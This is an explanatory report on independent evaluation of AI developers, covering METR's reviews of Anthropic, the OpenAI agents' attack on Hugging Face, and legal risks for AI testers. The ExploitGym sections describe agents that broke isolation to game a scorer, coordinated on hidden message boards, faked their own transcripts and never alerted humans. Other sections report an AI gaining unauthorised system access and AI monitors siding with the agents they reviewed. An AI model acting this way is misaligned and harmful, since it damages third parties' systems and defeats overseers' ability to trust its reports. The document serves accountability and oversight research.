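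*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a difference between the public and private versions of Anthropic's August report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two, which it considered more likely too high than too low, though it said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's own leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

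The public sentence was true if the central estimate of 1.97 was right, but that is only 1.5% below two, and nobody can measure the speed of research that precisely. An outsider with only the public version could not have known how close the figure was to two. This is one of the clearest examples of what METR's access has added to public knowledge.

The other document, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), shows the limits of that access. METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could still state its main conclusions about risk, and it had the right to say that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. The assessment included a table of the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss.

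Anthropic said it removed confidential information that could help other developers move faster. This is a serious reason, because competitors would want details of how a company doubled the speed of its research, and faster competitors would worsen the risk METR was assessing. The redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial lead, and readers can't weigh these motives without seeing the material. METR added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have read it differently, but other outside experts can't see it.

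Six weeks earlier, Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, had addressed this problem in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026). She argued that AI companies' claims about losing control of their models are too vague to verify, so evaluators should spend less effort checking claims and more producing evidence, and should publish as much of that evidence as they can. Companies could then copy each other's safety practices, scientists outside the industry could join the debate, and everyone could judge whether the evaluators were competent and whether they were too friendly to the companies.

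Cotra's last point applies directly to METR. If an evaluator publishes only a verdict, readers cannot tell whether the evaluator was careful or captured. Cotra accepts that companies will need some redactions to protect intellectual property. The November assessment suggests that these redactions can remove most of the evidence when the subject is research speed. They need not do so for monitoring or incident response, because a competitor that copied those details would improve its safety rather than speed up its research.

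### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic has revised its reports in response to METR's reviews, or at least during them. METR (2026) reviewed two versions of the sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, dated 11 February and 3 March, and expected Anthropic to update the public version to match the later one. Something similar happened with the section on automated research that METR had found inadequate. METR (2026) published its original review alongside an updated one and expected Anthropic to make matching changes to the public text. These revisions improve how Anthropic argues its case, which helps readers but doesn't by itself make a model safer.

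In August, Anthropic raised its own rating of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. METR may have influenced this by criticising Anthropic's earlier confidence, but the models had also become more capable since February, which would be enough to explain the new rating. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also lists changes to its rules on redaction and on how it has risk reports reviewed. METR had an interest in both subjects, though Anthropic may have had other reasons for these changes.

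The best evidence of an effect on Anthropic's conduct came from the company's scan of about 141,000 old transcripts. The scan found three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests, and Anthropic disclosed them in July 2026. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had connected it to the real internet.

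In August, Anthropic staff were collecting transcripts to share with METR when they noticed a set that an earlier scan had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked most relevant. The company found no other case as serious, according to its paper *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

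Anthropic, not METR, found the fourth incident, because it had to put its records in order for somebody else. It might have come across the incident eventually anyway. Bovens's point about organisations that adjust before a verdict applies here, except that Anthropic left a public record by explaining how it happened.

Anthropic has also changed its terms for METR. It still had a right of veto for the October review. Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that in the same month Anthropic let six METR employees into its offices, and that they can publish their conclusions without its approval. Anthropic did this after public alarm about AI risk and a White House accord in which companies promised to work with outside evaluators, so METR's reviews were at most one of several causes. Anthropic had at least learned from those reviews that it could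 publish a critical review and carry on as before.

### Donations, tokens and friends

METR is funded mainly by donations and has accepted no money from AI companies. It can't accept gifts from employees of frontier AI companies, or gifts made at their direction. Its supporters include Schmidt Sciences, the Pew Charitable Trusts, people who work at the trading firm Jane Street, and the UK's AI Security Institute. A small part of its income comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office.

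METR's first large grant came through the Audacious Project, a funding programme housed at TED, which raised about $38 million for a joint project between METR and the research organisation RAND. About $17 million of this was for METR, according to its *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024). In late 2025, METR (2025) told donors that each of its main lines of work could use about $5 million the following year. By August 2026, it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. A lack of money is unlikely to limit its work in the near future.

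AI companies give METR large amounts of free API tokens, which it needs for evaluations, research and engineering. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, points out that tokens are the main thing these companies sell and that METR's supply is worth millions of dollars. But with $71 million in commitments, METR could now pay for much of it. Only developers can provide access to their unreleased models, so a threat to withdraw that access would worry METR more than having to pay for tokens.

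Gyges also links METR's funders to Anthropic. The main funders of Coefficient Giving, the philanthropic organisation that supports Epoch AI, have invested in Anthropic. Coefficient Giving's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, funded the Alignment Research Center, where METR began. Several prominent METR employees used to work at Coefficient Giving, and METR's recent funding includes $10 million from a RAND programme that Coefficient Giving had funded.

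METR confirms on its website that it came out of the Alignment Research Center. It names neither Coefficient Giving nor RAND among its current supporters, but the list ends with "many others". Gyges suspects that Coefficient Giving gave RAND the $10 million on the understanding that the money would reach METR, but concedes that this can't be proved. RAND and METR had been working together since 2024, which is a more ordinary explanation for RAND's interest. If the $10 million is part of the $71 million, it makes up about a seventh of that total.

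These ties matter less than a payment from Anthropic would. Donors who became rich partly through Anthropic shares would lose money if METR damaged the company. But they give to METR because they worry about AI, and would presumably be disappointed if it overlooked a danger. It's hard to tell which of these interests is stronger.

Personal ties are a better reason for concern. METR has disclosed that "some METR staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it works in a shared research centre which also hosts some of those employees. Gyges notes that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people they were auditing would normally have to withdraw. METR's stated policy is to reduce conflicts of interest where possible and disclose any that remain in the relevant reports. Disclosure helps readers discount a finding, but they can't know by how much. METR could also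 bar staff who have close friends or partners at a company from assessing that company, and state in each report that it had done so.

We can't tell from METR's reviews whether these ties have made it lenient. It has repeatedly and plainly criticised Anthropic's reasoning, which a captured reviewer would be unlikely to do. But in its reviews of October 2025 and of May, October and November 2026, it also accepted Anthropic's conclusion that risk was low. An honest reviewer would have accepted it too if the risk really was low. The harder test will come when METR believes a model is too dangerous and Anthropic wants to keep using it.

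### How much to show an evaluator

Apollo Research wants evaluators to have access to much more than the finished model, because testing a finished model can come too late and the model may recognise the tests. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four levels of assurance, from time-limited audits to continuous checks that would remain reliable even if the company tried to deceive the auditor. METR's level of access varied widely across its 2026 work, but none of that work reached the top level.

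| METR's work | Access included | Company's power over the text |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 summary, September | The model, for ten business days | Could review and edit it |
| Misalignment review, October | Anthropic's internal risk report | Could veto or redact it, but did neither |
| Frontier Risk Report, May | Internal models, raw reasoning and non-public facts from four companies | Could redact its own facts, but not block the report |
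| Research-speed assessment, November | Anthropic's private risk report and extensive other non-public data | Could redact non-public facts, and removed most of the key evidence |

Anthropic cut more of METR's evidence from publication when METR had deeper access. It cut nothing from the October review, which rested on a single document, but a great deal from the November assessment, for which METR had seen much more. These are only two cases, but the pattern makes sense because an evaluator with deeper access has more confidential information to protect. Apollo's argument for access still holds up well here, since METR learned of the weaker monitoring and the figure of 1.97 only by reading private material, and it managed to tell the public something about both.

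Anthropic's new arrangement gives METR even deeper access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six use company equipment and internal tools in Anthropic's offices, and that Anthropic can require redactions of certain sensitive findings. Anthropic cannot stop them from publishing their conclusions, as headlines stressed, but after the November assessment that right looks less valuable than it sounds. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, added that access is not enough without expertise and tests that others can repeat.

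Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Gyges objects that a bank can't tell its supervisor to leave, whereas Anthropic could take away any authority METR has. Protecting that authority needs a law, or at least a contract that is expensive to break. Gyges also doubts that METR, with about 35 employees, can keep watch on a company of thousands. Money and software can partly solve this problem. Nobody could read 481 million transcripts, so evaluators will have AI do most of the reading, as Anthropic did.

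Anthropic says evaluators should hold no shares in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Operational independence is difficult for evaluators who work in Anthropic's offices on Anthropic's computers.

### The security objection

Developers have a good argument against opening their files to a small nonprofit, because someone who stole its records could learn about unreleased models from several companies at once. In February, METR (2026) explained that it restricts such information to the researchers directly involved, who refer to the models by code names, and sorts everything it holds into six levels of confidentiality.

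In August METR disclosed two security incidents from earlier in the year. In the first, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models. Later, attackers systematically probed METR's internet-facing systems. METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive either time. The incidents show that attackers are interested in METR, and a company would have reason to ask about the incidents before sending it transcripts or internal data.

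Letting evaluators work on the developer's own machines answers much of this objection, because its secrets never have to leave the company. But a company can usually monitor computers it owns, so Anthropic might be able to see which files METR's staff open and infer what they are beginning to suspect.

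## The outside investigation of the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

A company that lets evaluators into its offices can also decide what they may investigate there. OpenAI did both in the summer of 2026, when it invited three outside researchers to examine how its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face.

In July OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether AI agents can exploit known weaknesses in software. It launched tens of thousands of agents, which were supposed to work separately and stay off the open internet. Many of the tasks were impossible, and some agents looked for ways to cheat, got online and found one another. On 11 July hundreds attacked Hugging Face, which shut them out two days later. On 16 July Hugging Face announced that an outside party had got into its systems, according to a letter from the Office of Representative Casar. OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its own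 models were responsible.

### Six days at OpenAI

The outside researchers were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety group Redwood Research, who worked under contract to METR. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), sets out their terms in unusual detail.

OpenAI gave the investigators two days on its premises at the end of July, then invited them back for 5–6 August and 15–16 August. OpenAI chose the period they could investigate, 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the records they read dated from 7 July or later.

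The two sides agreed on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the test had contributed to the incident. OpenAI asked for the last question, which was reasonable because ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30–40% of its targets can't be exploited in the intended way. The question also suited OpenAI, because the answer could shift some of the blame to the test.

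The researchers could not assess OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, the company's own investigation or its planned fixes. They also could not examine whether the incident was part of a broader pattern, how training had produced the behaviour, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

OpenAI agreed at the start that the researchers could describe the scope and terms of their work, but it could redact any other non-public information. Their private report to OpenAI quoted the agents' raw reasoning more than a hundred times. OpenAI allowed only thirty verbatim quotations in the public version, so the researchers paraphrased some of the rest. They also changed the structure, emphasis and tone of their drafts after hearing OpenAI's comments. They say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note otherwise.

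METR took no fee, but its team used about $400,000 in free API credits. The team needed the credits because it had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them several million tokens long, and only six days on site. Agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading and produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. The researchers were slow to notice some of the agents' mistakes. They also found that Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing, and in one case it failed to make clear that an agent had acted maliciously.

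Sol also had a conflict of interest, in a sense, because about 5% of the agents in the attack ran on it. The researchers noticed no lies in its analysis but could not rule them out.

### Testing the evidence for gaps

On the first visit, OpenAI supplied about 80 transcripts it had selected, and it later supplied about 200 more. The researchers did not know how much was missing. On 3 August they offered OpenAI a detailed list of the broader records they would need to be sure. OpenAI chose to go ahead without those records because collecting them would take substantial extra time.

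On their second visit, the researchers found a way to estimate how much was missing from the transcripts they had. The agents had communicated through an improvised message board, and the team had a copy of it. If the transcripts were complete, each message should also appear in the transcript of the agent that wrote it. The researchers drew messages at random and searched for the matching transcripts. Of 15 messages about the attack, they could trace only three. OpenAI repeated the check with a larger sample and estimated that the team's transcripts covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

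The researchers said in their next draft that they might be missing important events. OpenAI then collected about 1,200 transcripts, some of which the team already had, and invited the team back. This time the researchers traced 99 of 100 randomly chosen messages to an agent in their set. Some transcripts had gaps, so they estimated they had a little over 90% of the board's activity for the week of the attack.

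An invited evaluator therefore has some leverage, because a company that wants people to believe a report has a reason to fix the weaknesses that the evaluator plans to admit. The researchers discovered only during the extra visit that agents had faked parts of their own transcripts. If OpenAI had kept to the original two days, the public might never have found out.

### What the team established

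OpenAI had already said at the Black Hat security conference in early August that its agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May. The outside team showed that in the July operation, roughly 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files on the main board, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

The team also found that most of the agents attacked Hugging Face to learn how to fool an automatic scorer. Early reports had said that they wanted to steal the test's solutions. The agents had worked out how to produce the answers before the attack began, but they believed that the scorer would check how they had got them. OpenAI's scorer made no such check. In *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought*, Platformer acknowledged that it had repeated the earlier account.

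This correction is broadly sound, but the exact proportions are uncertain. Sol classified the motives of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time, labeling about 60% as mainly trying to understand or reach the scorer and about 30% as mainly seeking solutions or other agents' records. The researchers had no time to check these labels carefully.

At least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, contained faked records of what an agent had done. All the fakes the team found were small experiments, and the agents' reasoning about them concerned the scorer rather than people. No agent alerted a human to what was going on, and a search of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that had considered it.

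OpenAI published its own report on the same day, 26 August, and drew partly on the outside team's work. Some of the credit for what the public learned that day therefore cannot be divided between OpenAI and the outside team.

### Was it independent?

*OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (Kahn, 2026) listed commentators' objections, including that OpenAI had allowed only six days, excluded its earlier and later security failures from the investigation, and withheld the internal model that made up about 95% of the attackers. Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, told OpenAI that "hand-picked investigators" with supervised access were no substitute for publishing the logs (Casar, 2026). Some critics said the work should not be called independent because OpenAI could cut the text, stop the free credits and decline to invite anyone next time.

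Wijk and colleagues had already addressed some of this, writing that OpenAI had been "very forthcoming" and had shared over a thousand unredacted transcripts. OpenAI had also given them a tenfold higher limit on how fast they could run their analysis. Platformer added that no law had required OpenAI to make so much detail public.

But the researchers acknowledged in a footnote that a harsh report might discourage AI companies from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and that this concern "impacted judgment calls" while they were drafting, editing and negotiating redactions. They stood by their substantive conclusions, though readers can't tell which sentences would otherwise have been blunter.

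The findings about the agents are probably reliable, because they embarrassed OpenAI and the researchers tested whether their evidence was complete instead of taking the company's word for it. The inquiry's terms did much more to weaken it as a check on OpenAI, because they excluded the questions most likely to show that the company had been careless. For example, the researchers recorded that OpenAI opened a security investigation on 5 July, after its agents had caused an outage, and approved new experiments on 7 July, but they could not ask whether that approval was reasonable. Agents also gained full administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters between 13 and 19 July, but the period under investigation ended just as this began.

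### Letters, a hearing and a lawsuit

The first political responses came before the outside report and relied on what the companies had disclosed. Within days of OpenAI's admission, members of the House had proposed bills on halting dangerous models and auditing developers, according to a Reuters story carried by the Office of Representative Lieu. On 31 July, House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) asked OpenAI for a briefing. A group of state attorneys general told the company to preserve its records. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* describes OpenAI's decision to bring in METR and Redwood as a response to this pressure, which would mean that the disclosures led to the inquiry.

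The incident then returned to the news. Platformer attributes the renewed attention to the outside report, an essay about the report by Cotra, and a widely read post by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel.

The report's influence in Congress is clearest in Casar's second letter, dated 2 September. He used the team's figures for the number of agents and its finding that none had alerted a human. He added facts that the team had not been allowed to investigate, including a breach of OpenAI's internet restrictions on 26 May. He also asked about several subjects that the terms had excluded, such as whether the incident was part of a broader pattern.

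The letter also shows how a company can use a voluntary inquiry to avoid answering questions. Casar had asked for the logs on 10 August. OpenAI replied without providing them and referred him to the outside report, among other documents. The report helped Casar ask better questions, but OpenAI could also offer it in place of the evidence he wanted.

Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, wrote to OpenAI a week after Casar did. His letter (Office of Senator Blumenthal, 2026) cites the METR report for the agents' willingness to "sacrifice" themselves, but wrongly calls the agents decoys. They had risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. Blumenthal also asked whether OpenAI had denied the outside team anything it requested.

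Blumenthal's other main evidence came from researchers who had found nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website, written by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. Because the site was public, OpenAI could not limit the researchers' time or redact their findings. Volkswagen likewise had no such control over the West Virginia team, which rented the cars it tested.

Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, opened a subcommittee investigation in September and sent OpenAI 16 questions. Axios' *Scoop* reports that he was responding to OpenAI's own internal findings. He called the company's handling of the test "reckless" and complained that it had redacted many important details. The outside report probably added to the pressure on him, but his stated reason was OpenAI's account of its own conduct, which the outside team was not allowed to judge.

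Hawley's subcommittee held a hearing on 30 September. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declined an invitation to testify. METR's president, Chris Painter, did testify and gave senators his colleagues' figures. He wrote in his statement, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (2026), that policymakers needed reliable facts about what AI systems had actually done. Hawley used the hearing to promote a bill that would make companies liable for attacks by their agents, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026).

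Under Bovens's definition, accountability requires an actor to explain its own conduct. At this hearing, an outside evaluator explained what OpenAI's agents had done, but nobody from OpenAI was there to explain why the company had let the test continue.

Liu describes a lawsuit that is harder to trace to either report. On 29 September the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI in California under the state's computer-access law. It is seeking a court order against further unauthorised access, not damages. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit" but accepted that the breach was serious. The group could have learned of the break-in from the companies' own announcements, though the outside report may help it prove what the agents did.

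### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI shut down the internal model soon after the incident and barred its own researchers from using it. It also slowed the release of another model, and at the end of August it announced changes to its research infrastructure, testing and monitoring. OpenAI had taken or announced these measures before the public had read the outside report, so public reaction to the report can't have prompted them. The team's private drafts could have influenced the later measures, since OpenAI received the first draft on 1 August. The team could not say whether the planned fixes were adequate, because they were outside its scope.

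The researchers' experience raised doubts about one of OpenAI's planned fixes, which is to have AI models monitor other models' reasoning. Greenblatt wrote afterwards that the AI analyses he had relied on were often wrong, overconfident or very hard to understand, and Kahn took this as a warning about OpenAI's plan. The comparison is imperfect, because a monitor looking for one obvious kind of misconduct has an easier job than an analyst reconstructing a week of events. But a model biased in favour of the agents it is examining would be a problem in either role.

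On 3 September, eight days after the report appeared, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which it described as "less monitorable", according to Blumenthal's office. The report did not stop OpenAI from releasing a model that would make the next investigation harder.

### What an air-accident investigator could have done

Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, said the public would be furious if an aircraft manufacturer limited a crash investigation in this way. The US National Transportation Safety Board can investigate a crash without the manufacturer's invitation. Under Title 49 of the United States Code, its investigators can enter a crash site, inspect related records and demand evidence by subpoena. The manufacturer's engineers usually help, because they know the aircraft best, but the Board decides what to investigate and writes the report.

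On 28 July, METR described what a full inquiry into an AI incident would need. It wanted AI companies to log incidents systematically and independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst ones. The next day, it agreed to OpenAI's much narrower terms. The first column below is based on The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

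| What METR said a full inquiry needs | What the team had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved and reproduce the behaviour | No use of the internal model that made up about 95% of the attackers |
| Complete transcripts or test environments | Transcripts covering a little over 90% of the main message board's activity for one week |
| Interviews with staff | Detailed conversations with nine researchers |
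| Searches of the training data for similar incidents | Nothing, because the causes in training were out of scope |
| Weeks or months | Six days on site |

For the most thorough inquiries, METR also suggested experiments that remove parts of the training data to see whether the behaviour changes. These would be expensive, and a developer might reasonably refuse to run them after every minor incident. Rerunning the internal model in a secure setting would have been a more modest request. OpenAI had good reason to lock that model away, but doing so prevented anyone from testing what caused the attack.

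Two experts quoted by Common Dreams want a federal body that can compel documents and testimony and work with specialists such as METR. Those powers would remove the worry in the researchers' footnote that a company could punish a harsh report by refusing to cooperate next time. Companies might still hide incidents for fear of being sued. Air-accident law reduces that fear by keeping the Board's reports out of damages suits, and a law on AI incidents could do the same.

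Legal powers over evidence would not let an investigator force a developer to change anything. The Board can only recommend that a manufacturer redesign an aircraft, and the aviation regulator decides whether to enforce the recommendation. No US regulator has comparable authority over AI models.

An AI investigator would also need its own computing budget. It could then have a model from a different developer read the transcripts, instead of relying on one that had taken part in the attack. OpenAI might object to sending its secrets to a competitor, but the investigator could avoid this by running a downloadable model on its own machines.

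Finally, investigators need trustworthy records. Airliners have to carry flight recorders built to survive a crash. At OpenAI, the agents under investigation had faked parts of their own transcripts, and investigators with a subpoena would have received the same altered files.

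## Lawsuits, subpoenas and account bans faced by people who test AI

OpenAI invited the researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack, so they had little reason to fear that it would sue them. METR's confidentiality contracts specify what its staff may see and what they must keep secret. Most people who test AI models have no such agreement. They open an ordinary account, try to make a chatbot misbehave and publish the result, often breaching the terms they accepted when they signed up.

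### Which rules a tester might break

Testers are more likely to break a developer's terms of service than any other rule. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) found in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Midjourney and others prohibited many of the techniques that researchers had used to expose flaws. One is jailbreaking, or wording a request so that the model ignores its safeguards. The terms are meant to deter misuse of harmful output, but they apply equally to people who want to report it. If someone breaks the terms, the developer can close their account or sue them for breach of contract.

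The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American anti-hacking law, lets a company sue people who use its computers without authorisation or beyond what it has authorised. Some violations are also crimes. Courts have narrowed the Act. In 2021 the Supreme Court held that people who are allowed to use a computer do not break the Act merely by using it for a forbidden purpose. In 2022 a federal appeals court ruled that scraping public data (copying it automatically from a website) does not violate the Act, according to Techdirt's *Appeals Court Says That Scraping Public Data Off A Website Does Not* (2022). The second ruling is less helpful to people who test chatbots, because most chatbots require an account and their answers are private.

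When the New York Times sued OpenAI over copyright, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the case, alleging that the newspaper's research, which involved prompting its model, amounted to hacking. OpenAI was defending itself rather than suing a tester, but a tester's lawyer would have to take the argument seriously. The limits of the Act are still in dispute. Amazon has used it to win an order stopping Perplexity's AI tool from buying things on Amazon's site for users. *9th Circ. Fears Unknowns In Amazon's Fight With Perplexity AI* (Riley, 2026) reports that in June 2026 a Ninth Circuit judge worried about the "unintended consequences" of upholding that order. A broad ruling for Amazon could make it riskier to keep running automated tests after a company has objected.

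Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act prohibits bypassing technical locks on copyrighted works. It could apply to someone who breaks into a protected file to study a model, but it is doubtful whether a chatbot's refusal to answer counts as a lock.

The table gives a rough idea of the risks under American law for someone testing through an account.

| What the tester does | Breach of terms | Anti-hacking law | Law on bypassing locks |
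|---|---|---|---|
| Asks ordinary questions | Unlikely | Very unlikely | Very unlikely |
| Jailbreaks the chatbot to get forbidden answers | Likely | Unsettled | Doubtful |
| Opens a new account after a ban | Likely | More serious | Very unlikely |
| Gets into files or systems closed to users | Likely | Likely | Possible |

Defamation is missing from the table because it depends on what testers publish, not on how they test. The nonprofit in the warfarin example would face little legal risk if it asked its questions normally and reported the answers accurately. A tester who downloads a model and runs it privately has no account to lose, which is one reason researchers did so much early work on Meta's Llama models. They still had to obey a licence, and Llama 2's ended a user's rights if the user relied on the model's output in an intellectual-property lawsuit.

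### X Corp. v. Center for Countering Digital Hate

The closest guide to how a court might treat someone who tests AI uninvited is a case about social media. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit, researches and campaigns against online hate and misinformation. Its February 2023 report "Toxic Twitter" estimated that Twitter would earn up to $19 million a year in advertising from ten accounts that its new owner, Elon Musk, had reinstated.

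CCDH had collected those accounts' tweets with a scraping tool, although the terms it accepted when it opened an account in 2019 prohibited scraping without consent. Twitter, by then called X, also alleged that CCDH had borrowed the European Climate Foundation's login to Brandwatch, a company that analyses social-media data under licence from X.

X sued CCDH in July 2023, making four claims about how CCDH had got the data: that it had broken its contract with X by scraping, broken the anti-hacking law by using the Brandwatch data, interfered with Brandwatch's contract with X, and induced Brandwatch to break that contract. X did not claim defamation, for which it would probably have had to prove that CCDH had knowingly or recklessly said something false, as Suzuki had to. CCDH argued that X wanted to avoid handing over evidence about what was on its platform.

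X sought damages mainly for lost advertising, which had little to do with data. The company claimed to have lost at least tens of millions of dollars because at least eight advertisers had stopped spending after seeing CCDH's publications and at least five more had shelved planned campaigns.

Judge Charles Breyer dismissed the case in March 2024. "This case is about punishing the Defendants for their speech," he wrote in the decision (FindLaw, *Order Granting CCDH Motion to Dismiss and Strike*). He first ruled that California's anti-SLAPP law, which had also protected Consumers Union against Sharper Image, covered the three state-law claims. He reasoned that gathering data for a report is part of reporting, so the law can apply even if the researchers gathered the data improperly. X therefore had to show a reasonable probability of winning.

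X could not do this because of the damages it had chosen to seek. Its lawyers conceded that X would not have suffered any of the losses it alleged if CCDH had scraped the tweets and then thrown them away. Under California contract law, a company can generally recover only losses that the other side could have foreseen when it made the contract. X had not alleged that CCDH should have known in 2019, three years before Musk bought the company, that scraping would cost X tens of millions of dollars.

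The anti-hacking claim failed because X had not adequately alleged a loss, Naham reports. X had said it spent more than $5,000 investigating. The claim concerned the borrowed login, which looks more like unauthorised access than scraping public tweets does, so the ruling offers little guidance on scraping, although the digital-rights group EFF, which supported CCDH, described the claim as an attack on that practice. Breyer also refused to let X file a revised complaint, according to Courthouse News' *Judge dumps X data scraping suit against hate speech monitor*.

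The ruling is encouraging for AI testers because it makes it hard for a company to recover the cost of bad publicity without proving defamation. But Breyer did not decide whether CCDH had broken its contract or whether the ban on scraping was valid. A developer could bring a smaller, more plausible claim, such as for the computing cost of 100,000 automated prompts. It could also close the tester's account, which requires no proof of damage. Breyer acknowledged the "David and Goliath dynamic" but added that the law doesn't stop big companies from suing small nonprofits.

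X appealed and accused Breyer of turning a "vanilla breach of contract" claim into a defamation claim that it had never made, according to MLex's *X Corp. moves to revive data-scraping case against Center for Countering Digital* (2024). Almost all the harm X described came from the publications, though X is right in general that a company should be able to sue over stolen data whether or not the thief publishes anything. The Ninth Circuit had heard the appeal by the start of October 2026. Law360's *9th Circ. Judges Doubt X's Claims Against Anti-Hate Group* reports that one judge questioned X's theory of damages and another doubted that the nonprofits could be liable for publishing true information. There seems to have been no ruling by early December.

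Other defendants may be less fortunate. Haynes Boone's *Ninth Circuit Eliminates Right of Immediate Appeal from Denials of California Anti-SLAPP* explains that in federal courts in the western states, a defendant who loses an anti-SLAPP motion can no longer appeal immediately. A nonprofit could therefore have to pay for years of litigation before a higher court reviewed the denial. A company may also sue abroad, as X has done in Ireland and Singapore against another watchdog, Media Matters. In December 2025 the Ninth Circuit overturned an order blocking those cases, ruling that Media Matters had waited too long to seek it. Media Matters said it had spent millions of dollars fighting X, according to Bloomberg Law's *X Can Proceed With International Lawsuits Against Media Matters* (2025).

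### The government's case against CCDH's head

In December 2025 the US State Department imposed visa bans on CCDH's British chief executive, Imran Ahmed, and four other Europeans, including the former EU commissioner Thierry Breton, according to Reuters' *US Judge halts detention of anti-disinformation campaigner Imran Ahmed* (2025). LBC's *British online campaigner vows to fight US deportation threat* reports that the secretary of state, Marco Rubio, accused them of leading "efforts to coerce American platforms to punish American viewpoints they oppose".

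Ahmed is a permanent resident of the United States, and his wife and child are US citizens. The government was trying to deport him under a provision that allows deportation on foreign-policy grounds, according to JURIST's *US federal judge blocks deportation bid against online disinformation researcher Imran Ahmed* (2025). He sued, arguing that the government was punishing him for his research and advocacy. On 25 December a judge temporarily barred the government from detaining him.

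Another judge, Loretta Preska, dismissed Ahmed's suit on 8 September 2026. She said he "very well may have valid causes of action", but concluded that a recent appeal ruling left her without jurisdiction. She kept the ban on detention in force for five business days so that he could appeal (Singh and Raymond, *US judge dismisses suit by British anti-disinformation activist against deporting him*, 2026). CCDH then asked her to extend the ban (CCDH, *We will not be silenced*, 2026). In July a different federal judge had blocked the administration from enforcing its policy of deporting foreigners who study disinformation and hate speech on social media, or denying them visas.

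The government imposed the visa ban over CCDH's campaigning about social media, not over AI testing. CCDH now also studies AI, and after the ban, in 2026, it reported that Musk's chatbot Grok had generated three million sexualised images in 11 days, including 23,000 depicting children. Still, many AI researchers in the United States are foreign citizens. A court can make a company pay a tester's legal fees, but that would not help a researcher who had already had to leave the country.

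### OpenAI's subpoenas

A company can also burden its critics without suing them. In 2025, during its legal dispute with Musk, OpenAI sent subpoenas to at least seven nonprofits. A subpoena is a legally binding demand for evidence, and the recipient does not have to be a party to the case or have done anything wrong.

These groups were more campaigners and watchdogs than testers. Encode was lobbying for SB 53, a California AI safety bill. The Midas Project monitors AI companies and had produced *The OpenAI Files*, a 50-page report on OpenAI's history. Field (2025) reports in *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* that Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder and only employee, learned of the subpoena on the evening of 19 August, when his roommate texted that a man was at their door with legal documents.

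In its subpoenas, OpenAI asked for information about donors and all communications that mentioned Musk, Meta or Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, according to Particle News' *OpenAI's subpoenas draw backlash from nonprofits in Musk lawsuit*. Recipients said OpenAI also wanted their private messages about SB 53.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said the company wanted to know who was funding newly active critics and whether they had coordinated with Musk, who was challenging its restructuring. The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas* reports his view that Encode had sided with Musk early on. He also denied that OpenAI had opposed SB 53, saying it had only submitted comments on making the bill consistent with other standards.

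OpenAI was entitled to ask whether Musk had secretly paid its critics, because such payments would have been relevant to the lawsuit. The Midas Project, Encode and the San Francisco Foundation denied receiving money from him. OpenAI's wider demands are harder to defend. Six of the seven groups had taken no part in the case, and the seventh had filed a supporting brief but denied any contact with Musk. The messages OpenAI sought about a state bill would have revealed the groups' lobbying plans to a company with an interest in that bill.

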